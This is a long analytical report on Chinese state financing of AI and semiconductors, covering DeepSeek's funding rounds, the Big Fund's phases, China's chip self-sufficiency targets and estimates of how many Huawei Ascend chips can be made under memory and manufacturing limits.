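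Chinese private investors could not replace them. New asset-management rules in 2018 restricted the savings products that had been the largest source of domestic private money for venture funds. In 2021 regulators began a crackdown on technology companies, fining Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive conduct and then targeting Tencent, Meituan and others. Regulators also opened a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company DiDi around the time of its New York listing and ordered app stores to remove its apps, and DiDi later had to delist. Investors saw that the government could sharply reduce the value of a successful company within weeks, and that a foreign listing might not protect them.

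By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade. State-owned capital provided 82% of new contributions from limited partners, the investors who supply a venture fund's money but do not run it. Private investors were putting in so little that the state's share would have risen even if state investors had contributed no more than before. The state's own regulatory crackdown had helped cause this drop in private investment, so an estimate of how much state money sped up AI should subtract how much the crackdown slowed it. The net effect could be small even if the guidance funds worked well.

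### How state-backed companies perform

If officials choose companies for political reasons, their investments might do badly. Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024). They used data on government and private venture funds in China to compare where each kind invested, how the companies had performed beforehand and how they grew afterwards. They also looked at which kind invested first.

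Government funds spread their investments over more of the country than private funds did. They chose AI companies with weaker records, but those companies then improved more than the ones private funds had chosen. Private funds also tended to invest in a company after the government had, especially when its hometown government had backed it despite a weak record. Part of Beraja and colleagues' explanation is that local officials may know things about a local company that an investor in Shanghai does not, and private funds learn some of this from seeing where the officials invest.

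These results count against the view that officials simply waste the money. They don't prove that government money made the companies grow, because a company with a weak record has more room to improve, and a local government that owns shares in a company may also buy its products. Private investors may follow the state because they have learned that the company is good, or because they expect officials to protect it. The results fit both explanations, but the state helps direct capital to better technology only in the first. The study also provides little evidence about frontier models, which a handful of unusually expensive companies develop.

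### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek was the most important Chinese developer to do without outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it released V3, R1 and a preview of V4 before completing its first outside fundraising in June 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that the company raised outside money to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits.

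The state supplied only 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round, all of it through the national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan. Early reports, among them The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, had suggested that the state would take the lead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, invested around 20 billion yuan of his own, out of about 50 billion ($7.4 billion), according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Tencent invested 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman 5 billion. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts the national AI fund's stake in the company at about 0.28%, which is consistent with the valuation of about 351 billion yuan implied by a luggage maker's stock-exchange filing.

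The national AI fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. The others had to invest through a partnership controlled by Liang, give up their voting rights and hold their shares for five years unless the company lists sooner. The fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Its 0.28% stake is too small to decide a vote alone, but it lets the state vote as a shareholder, which Tencent cannot do despite investing much more.

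By October the state's part had grown. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, according to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the total, or roughly 28 billion yuan. The national AI fund again invested only 1 billion yuan. The rest of the state money came from state-owned companies and financial institutions, including China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and China Life, which invested 2 to 8 billion yuan each.

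| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | About 350 to 400 billion yuan | About 615 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Of which the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

DeepSeek was valued at about 615.5 billion yuan after the second funding round, according to registry records in Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). State investors supplied about a fifth of the money in the two rounds, but at that valuation they own only around 5% of the company. State ownership of an investor also doesn't show that a ministry told it to invest. China Mobile, for example, sells cloud computing and could want a stake in a leading developer for commercial reasons.

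DeepSeek released its best-known models before the state held any shares, so it is hard to credit the state with the company's success. State money could matter more for its future work. But Yicai attributes the larger second funding round to overwhelming demand from investors, so private investors might have provided much of the state's share if the state had not invested.

Other developers may have relied more on state money. Fortune (2026) describes state-backed capital as the anchor of some of the largest funding rounds. It lists $700 million for the model developer Moonshot and about $717 million for its rival StepFun, both raised around January 2026. The chip designer Moore Threads had raised $720 million a year earlier.

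### State funds and company budgets

The central government's 100 billion yuan for the national venture fund averages 10 billion a year over its ten-year investment period, and that money is shared between AI, biomedicine, aerospace, quantum technology and other fields. The Next Web reports that Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on AI in 2025 and plans to double that in 2026, to more than half the size of the national AI fund. Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the size of the AI fund.

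American companies spend on a much larger scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported roughly $400 billion (nearly 3 trillion yuan) of combined capital spending for 2025, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them, and planned much more for 2026. China's guidance funds, excluding infrastructure partnerships, took about two decades to collect 6.44 trillion yuan in commitments for all the industries they support.

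The comparison somewhat understates the Chinese state's relative spending, because it leaves out bank loans, tax breaks and subsidized computing, while Amazon's total includes warehouses. State investors also put much more into chip factories than into AI developers. The third phase of the Big Fund alone has 344 billion yuan of registered capital. But for training frontier models, the budgets of large private companies matter more than the guidance funds.

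Computing also costs more in China. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price there of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what buyers pay in most countries, according to Zhidongxi. That was one reason the company doubled its target. A sub-fund of the national venture fund may invest at most 50 million yuan in one company, which would buy fewer than three of these servers. The venture fund might help a startup with a new chip design or a robot hand, but it can't pay for a frontier training run.

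### Herding, and the case for overinvestment

Critics say guidance funds lead everyone to invest in the same things. After Beijing names a priority, provinces and cities rewrite their funds' mandates to match, and private investors follow. Wang finds this pattern in two parts of the AI industry.

China's "hundred model war" followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By the middle of 2023 the country had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called this a significant waste of resources, "particularly computing power". The wasted computing power matters more for AI timelines than the wasted money, because a government can replace money but can't easily replace advanced chips while export controls limit the supply. Chips used to train near-duplicate models are unavailable to the best research teams.

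Still, the state was probably not the main cause. ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in many countries, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had commercial reasons to join it.

Robotics funding follows official signals more closely. In November 2023 the industry ministry called humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology, and provinces and cities soon had action plans and funds for them. Chinese startups in embodied AI completed 610 funding rounds worth about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker founded in 2016, was fairly obscure before the ministry's announcement. Afterward it raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors, and it has since applied for a stock-market listing that would value it at 42 billion yuan.

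Wang accepts that the system wastes capital but argues that overinvestment also builds industries. When too many companies sell similar products, they must cut prices and improve quickly. This gets the technology into use and pushes the survivors to look for customers abroad, as happened with electric cars. The price of using a Chinese language model fell by more than 90% during the hundred model war. Customers of China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. In early 2026 Chinese models overtook American ones in tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and Chinese open-weight models made up about 41% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

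This is good evidence that competition made Chinese models cheap and popular, which is what Beijing wants from AI Plus, but weaker evidence that state funds were responsible. Better algorithms lowered prices everywhere, and DeepSeek, which did much to start the price war, was funded by a hedge fund's profits. An industry can also have low prices and many users without getting closer to the frontier. Price wars may even slow its progress, because companies that earn little on each customer have less to spend on research.

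Officially, Beijing does not seem to accept the case for overinvestment. Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and under trial measures on the direction of government investment funds, published in January 2026, fund planners are supposed to avoid duplicating one another and crowding out other investors. Many of the observers Wang describes doubt that the government will enforce such instructions, since the overcapacity that ruins investors also spreads AI through the economy. In November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission said that "future industries", which Chinese policymakers class separately from emerging ones, take a long time to develop and carry high market risks. The official said the government should spend more on them and improve the arrangements for sharing risk.

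## What has the national chip fund achieved?

The Big Fund has launched three phases since 2014, with announced capital of about 687 billion yuan, mostly for chip factories and their suppliers. It owns part of SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), and of the country's two leading memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. All three companies have grown greatly, but China missed its chip self-sufficiency targets for 2020 and 2025.

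### How the fund invests

Each phase is a separate investment company with its own shareholders. The finance ministry led Phase II, and *谁在重仓中国DRAM龙头？* (姚, 2026) lists China Tobacco, an arm of China Development Bank, and state investors from Shanghai, Wuhan and Chengdu among the other backers. The ministry also has the largest stake in Phase III, alongside state banks and local investment firms, according to Fortune (2024). Huaxin Investment Management manages all three phases, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending*.

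The fund normally takes a minority stake and leaves the company in control. A typical example is the factory that the foundry Hua Hong is building in Wuxi. It will cost $6.95 billion, funded by $2.78 billion of debt and $4.17 billion of equity, according to 黄 (2026), in *为了“把握半导体行业发展机遇” ！56亿元募资改道无锡三期，华虹宏力加码12英寸特色工艺*. Hua Hong and a subsidiary are providing 51% of the equity, a Wuxi investment company 20%, and a policy-finance company 14%. A Phase III sub-fund is paying $625.5 million for the remaining 15%. That covers 9% of the factory's cost, but it also makes the debt easier to raise, because shareholders lose their money before lenders do.

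### From factories to tools, and partly back

| Phase | Start | Capital | Priorities | Main holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Factories, with some packaging, tools and design software | SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC, the packaging firm JCET, the toolmaker NAURA |
| II | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Factories, memory and more of the supply chain | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Tools, materials, packaging and AI chips; recently factories too | The toolmakers AMEC and Piotech Jianke, Hua Hong's Wuxi factory, the national AI fund |

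Phase I invested in 23 companies and 75 projects, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). It prioritized manufacturing because China had few large chip factories. By the time Phase II began, the United States had started to restrict Chinese chip companies, and supplies of foreign tools looked less secure. Asia Society's *China’s Big Fund 3.0* emphasizes Phase II's focus on etching machines and testing equipment. However, Phase II's largest single investment was $1.5 billion in the chipmaker SMIC.

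Phase III began operating on 31 December 2024 and at first avoided ordinary factories. It put 450 million yuan into Piotech Jianke, which makes machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked chips that can be used in high-bandwidth memory. It also bought 53% of the 1.5 billion yuan in shares that AMEC, a maker of etching machines, issued to help pay for an acquisition, as 钛媒体 (2026) reports. These are small amounts for a fund of 344 billion yuan. Phase III may also have had less money than announced, since GuruFocus, an investor website, reported that the fund had yet to raise the full amount.

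The fund then turned back toward factories. Its stake in Hua Hong's Wuxi plant, worth about 4.2 billion yuan, is several times the size of its AMEC and Piotech Jianke investments combined. The plant will make power, analog and flash-memory chips for products such as cars and industrial machines, not advanced AI processors. The sub-fund that bought the stake had previously handled packaging and chip-design rights. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026), a running collection of reports, describes a broader move in November toward large factories and acquisitions of toolmakers.

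Phase III's $47.5 billion is larger than the $39 billion that the US CHIPS Act set aside for manufacturing subsidies, as Alice Li's *Where has China’s push for chip self-reliance taken it?* (2026) notes. But the American money is in grants, which companies keep. The Big Fund buys shares it can later sell and plans to support the industry over 15 years, according to Bork's *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*.

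### Who owns the memory makers?

Local governments own much more of the memory makers than the Big Fund does. When CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026, investors controlled by the city of Hefei held about 33% of it and Anhui province held 7.1%, while the Big Fund's Phase II held 7.9%, according to 字母榜's *长鑫盛宴，谁在饱餐？* (2026). At YMTC, which has applied to list, the two largest shareholders belong to the Hubei provincial group of state investors and hold 26.5% and 25.4%, according to 东方财富网's *长存控股冲刺IPO 一图起底29家发行前股东* (2026). The Big Fund's Phases I and II hold about 12% and 11%.

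CXMT's listing gave the fund a huge paper gain. The shares closed their first day 466% above the offer price, making Phase II's stake worth about 258 billion yuan, more than the whole phase had raised. Hefei had reportedly invested around 24.8 billion yuan over ten years for shares now worth more than a trillion. Neither could sell such a large holding without pushing the price down.

The valuation also owes a lot to lucky timing. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, and had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned a net profit of 33 billion yuan. 证券时报's *如何理解长鑫科技的3万亿估值？* explains that its larger Korean rivals had moved production to high-bandwidth memory for AI, which left ordinary DRAM scarce and expensive. CXMT had factories ready when prices soared because the state had tolerated its losses, but no official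 in 2016 could have planned on the AI boom.

### Corruption and failed projects

From July 2022, corruption investigations brought down several of the fund's executives, including Ding Wenwu, its former general manager, and Lu Jun, a former president. Both were still awaiting trial in early 2026, according to *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a policy briefing that draws on Caixin. Without verdicts, it is hard to tell how much money the fund lost or whether bribes changed what it bought.

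The most spectacular failures were local. Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) started in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced chip production, almost as much as all of Phase I. Its founders had no record in chipmaking. A district government took over the project in November 2020, and it shut down the following year without making chips for sale. Smaller companies also failed, including Jian Wen Lu, a once-promising maker of 5G chips founded in 2016 by a former engineer at the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Seimitsu. By July 2025, DIGITIMES was describing its collapse. Wuhan is also home to YMTC, one of the state's best investments.

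Beijing responded by tightening control over both kinds of spending. In October 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission warned that officials who supported a chip project would be held responsible for serious losses. After the corruption cases, the government gave Phase III a narrower mandate focused on products that China struggles to buy or make. Investors expected its managers to be more cautious. That caution should prevent another HSMC, but managers who fear an investigation may pass over risky companies for established ones, which private investors would be more willing to finance anyway.

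### Sales, a share swap and new funds

Phase I is now mostly selling its stakes, while Phase II is both buying and selling. Since February 2026, the fund has announced or completed sales of shares in at least five companies. It planned to sell up to 2% of Anlogic, a loss-making chip designer in which it owned 5.73%, and up to 3% of a Shanghai wafer producer. The fund held 22.86% of the wafer producer when it listed in 2020 and 15.49% before the latest sale.

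Caixin sees the sales as a sign that a decade of state support is ending and that companies must now survive without it. This seems too strong. Phase I is more than 11 years old, and an investment fund of that age would normally be selling. The fund still owns most of its stake in several of the companies, and Phase III is making new investments.

The SMIC deal of June 2026 also strengthened the state's position. SMIC issued 547 million shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), to five shareholders of its Beijing subsidiary, SMNC, in exchange for the 49% of SMNC it did not own. The Big Fund was one of the five and became SMIC's third-largest shareholder. Its new shares are listed, which makes them much easier to sell than a stake in a subsidiary. SMIC received no new cash from the swap, although Cao (2026) sees the deal as evidence that Beijing still relies on the fund to finance expansion.

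Other investors are also setting up chip funds. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds* (Feng, 2026) reports that the state-owned insurer China Life announced a 5 billion yuan fund in July and is supplying all but a million yuan itself. CXMT, Alibaba, AMEC and others had formed a 3.91 billion yuan fund in June. In October, three listed chip companies and state investors from Shanghai and Kunshan set up a 2.5 billion yuan fund, according to 东方财富网's *三家科创板上市半导体公司+沪昆两地国资 组建25亿元私募股权投资基金* (2026). Together the three funds equal only about 3% of Phase III's announced capital, but they are a sign that successful chip companies now have money to invest in their suppliers.

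### The targets for 2020 and 2025

In its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, the State Council aimed for Chinese production to meet 40% of the country's chip needs by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to Tiffert (2023). The government does not regularly publish a figure for its progress, and outside estimates vary widely.

| Year | Goal | Estimated or forecast share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | 6% from Chinese-owned factories; 16% from all factories in China; about 30% by official count |
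| 2024 | None | 14% by value; about 33% in another estimate |
| 2025 | 70% | 19.4%, in a forecast made several years earlier |
| 2030 | 80%, set by industry executives | About 37% by value |

The 2020 figures come from Nikkei Asia's *‘Made in China’ chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency*, which took the two lower ones from the research firm IC Insights. eeNews Analog's *China will miss 2025 IC self-sufficiency goals* reports IC Insights' forecast for 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated the 14% for 2024 and the 37% for 2030. The 33% comes from Chinascope's summary of Nikkei's reporting. The new 80% goal comes from 13 company executives, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026).

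Much of the disagreement is about whether to count foreign-owned factories. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all make chips in China, and foreign-owned plants accounted for 10 of the 16 percentage points in 2020. Those plants should count if the aim is local jobs, but not if it is protection from foreign sanctions, because their owners depend on American technology and must follow American rules.

Self-sufficiency also differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by number of chips or by value. Suppose a country buys 90 simple chips for $1 each and ten processors for $91 each, and makes only the simple ones itself. It is 90% self-sufficient by number and 9% by value. China's output reached a record 484.3 billion chips in 2025, up 85% from 2020, but it still imports most of the expensive ones. Measures by value also change with prices. The surge in memory prices will raise China's share in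 2026 by much more than the growth in the number of chips its factories make.

China falls short of its targets by every method. Even the official count was ten percentage points below the target in 2020, and none of these estimates puts China close to 70% in 2025.

China has made faster progress in chipmaking tools. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Sherri Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese machines made up about 35% of those installed in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. YMTC wants up to 70% of the tools in its fourth factory to be Chinese, but its advanced products still depend on foreign suppliers, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Levi Li, 2026). *Roadblocks to China’s chip self-sufficiency dream* (Oxford Economics, 2025) points out that Beijing now aims to make the machines and materials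 as well as the chips, so complete self-sufficiency has become harder to reach.

### What would have happened without the fund?

The fund has invested in so many of China's leading chip companies that there is no good comparison group. The best available test is who else was willing to invest in these companies, and when.

Chip designers could probably have managed without the fund. They own no factories, need relatively little capital and have long attracted private investors. Large toolmakers could probably manage without it today. AMEC is putting hundreds of millions of yuan into other companies' funds, so it could surely have found another buyer for its shares. Hua Hong raised about 21 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in 2023, and its Wuxi plant makes established products, so it could probably have borrowed the 9% of the plant's cost that the fund covered, or built more slowly.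 Small toolmakers probably needed the fund more in its early years. Before the export controls, Chinese factories could buy better foreign machines, so a company such as Piotech, an early Phase I investment, had much less to offer private investors.

CXMT needed state support, but it may not have needed the Big Fund. Hefei supported it from 2016, three years before Phase II existed, and CXMT launched its first major product in 2019. Alibaba and Tencent did not invest until 2022. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) credits Hefei with continuing to invest through downturns, and cites a professor who argues that governments take early risks that private investors cannot or will not bear. Xinhua is a state news agency and has a motive to praise state investment, but the dates and the years of losses support the claim. Without Phase II, CXMT would probably have grown more slowly or Hefei would have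 paid more.

The case for the fund is stronger at YMTC. 中国经济周刊's *长存控股来了！金融机构股东图谱浮现* (2026) reports that Phase I was a founding shareholder in 2016, both directly and through the company's largest shareholder at the time. Few private investors would have financed a newcomer to compete with Samsung in such an expensive business. The fund mattered less once YMTC was established. In September 2025 the company launched a $2.9 billion expansion with investors from Hubei and no new money from the fund.

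SMIC had been making chips since the early 2000s and would have survived without state support by making ordinary ones. That support probably made the most difference to its advanced production. American controls force SMIC to make small transistors with older machines, at high cost, and its quarterly profit in early 2026 was about a twentieth of CXMT's. An investor interested only in profit would have preferred more plants like the one in Wuxi. The fund's owners also wanted a domestic source of advanced processors, so they had a reason to pay for capacity that earned less.

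## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

SMIC makes its most advanced chips largely for Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, China's best-selling domestic AI chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to a model by the research group Epoch AI, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million of its own. The average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as fast, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. More than 40% of Huawei's total will come from chips with foreign memory, so it could not produce that much with Chinese parts alone.

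### How two gaps multiply to 25

A company's output of computing power is the number of chips it makes times the average performance of each.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

The two advantages multiply (3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26), and Epoch AI puts the combined advantage at roughly 25. These are estimates, but even the values in Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei put its share at only 6%.

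Epoch compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's new Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100e. The 950's two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, have the same processor but different memory. Huawei also still makes the older 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
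|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese LPDDR, a slower kind common in phones | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column follows from Epoch's totals if each 950 counts as half an H100. Each 910C then counts as about 0.8 of an H100, so Huawei's new chip has a lower peak speed than the old one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire noted the same drop in Huawei's published plans and suggested that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

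Huawei's position looks better when we account for price. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move equal amounts of data to and from memory per dollar. For work that depends mostly on memory speed, a Chinese buyer might lose little by choosing Huawei, but would have difficulty getting enough chips.

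### Memory

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than anything else in 2026. To make HBM, a manufacturer thins DRAM chips, stacks eight or more of them and runs thousands of tiny vertical connections through them. CXMT, the DRAM maker backed by Hefei's government, is only now learning to do this in volume.

Huawei has been making AI chips with stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how China built up the stockpile. The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and gave sellers until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those few weeks. Altogether China bought about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

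CXMT was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Epoch adds a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller maker that supplies only Huawei in the model.

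Epoch also adjusts for timing. It assumes that CXMT reaches each year's wafer rate only at the end of that year, and it allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip. Together these adjustments cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters, to 240,000. That is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues had forecast a year earlier, but Epoch's wafer figures also come from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is only limited support for either estimate.

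Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They thought slower memory such as LPDDR was unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in half of its chips by splitting the work of running a model into two stages. In the first stage, prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. The 950PR is for prefill, where slow memory matters less. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 950PR's memory bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which Huawei intends for decode and training.

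This was a clever way around the shortage, but it means half of Huawei's 2026 output is poorly suited to training frontier models.

### Transistors, yield and packaging

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million with the process for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030. TSMC plans to introduce a 1.6-nanometer-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometer one by 2029, while SMIC, without EUV machines, can only refine 5-to-7-nanometer-class processes. Making finer features with DUV would take even more exposures per layer, which would cause more errors.

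Errors hurt large chips most. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of good dies is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives an example that starts from one of Huawei's phone processors, with an area of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would yield only 12%.

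This helps explain why the 950 is slower than the 910C. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with about 35% of the smaller ones. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so it would produce more than three times as many working ones. Each 950 has only about two-thirds of a 910C's peak speed, but Huawei would still get roughly twice as much computing power from each wafer. So the weaker chip may be a sensible response to SMIC's yields, which would fit McGuire's suspicion that the factories were struggling.

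But SMIC probably doesn't limit the number of chips. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7-nanometer and better processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculate that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies, and that with unlimited HBM Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories. Before SMIC was ready, Huawei evaded the export controls to get more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, and it relied heavily on them in 2024 and 2025.

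Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. China is fairly good at packaging, because foreign chip companies have been sending that work to firms such as JCET for decades. But a bigger package has more parts that can fail, and when one fails, the manufacturer may have to throw away all the dies and memory inside it. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

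### Software, and DeepSeek's failed training run

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools that most AI researchers already know. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is much harder to use.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the attempt had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Training is easily disrupted because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, constantly exchanging results. Epoch treats the failure as a software problem, though faulty chips or connections could have contributed, and software and hardware faults are hard to tell apart when a run keeps crashing.

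Running a finished model is easier than training one, since a small group of chips can do it and a fault interrupts only some users. By April 2025, Huawei's cloud service had adapted more than 160 outside models, including DeepSeek's, to Ascend chips, according to Tencent Technology's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Even at this task, Huawei's chips fall short of their specifications. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, while its peak speed implies about 80%. If the newer chips fall short in the same way, the real gap in 2026 is wider than 25-fold.

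Software can also improve much faster than factories. Epoch cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip after a change to the software running the model. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and designed the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they have good reason to fix the bottlenecks. One failed run on an older generation of chips is therefore weak evidence about 2028. But Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, which suggests that the problem is far from solved.

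### Why the bottleneck moves by 2028

If HBM is the limit, a company's output depends on how much HBM it can get and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei on both. Because it counts only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM, it puts the 2026 gap at about 200-fold rather than 25-fold.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
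| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly and should waste less of its output. But Nvidia's chips are getting faster much sooner than Huawei's, so the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows. By 2028 another gigabyte of HBM would still help Huawei, but far less than it would help Nvidia. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte, but it would then need many more wafers from SMIC, and logic might become the bottleneck again.

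Part of this shift depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip, which it has not finalized. Early reports said a terabyte, but because HBM is scarce everywhere, Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch assumes 256. With a terabyte, Rubin Ultra would have only a quarter as much computing power per gigabyte as Epoch assumes, and Nvidia could make far fewer chips from the same supply of HBM. Huawei would then appear closer to Nvidia in 2028, but because of Nvidia's memory choice rather than any improvement by Huawei.

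Huawei also does better on memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is generating answers. By that measure, its output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

After Epoch built its model, Huawei moved its schedule forward. On 17 September 2026 it announced that the Ascend 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The 970 and 980 are to follow in 2028 and 2029, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026). Launching the 960 early would do little for total computing output while HBM is scarce. The chip should be twice as fast as the 950, but in the 2025 specifications that Forrester lists, it also has twice as much memory as the full 950DT (288 gigabytes against 144), so a gigabyte of HBM would support the same amount of computing in either chip. At the same event Huawei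 acknowledged that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot satisfy its customers at home.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for its slower chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips through a fast optical network, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Customers have installed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

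Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, is supposed to link up to 8,192 chips. At full size, it would have about the same peak speed as 17 Nvidia B300 racks, which contain roughly 1,200 chips in total. Each chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other chip in the same rack at full speed. The Atlas 950 would have 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total, so data going to a distant chip would pass through shared links that can become congested.

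This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many smaller networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are mostly tiny. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well those systems perform.

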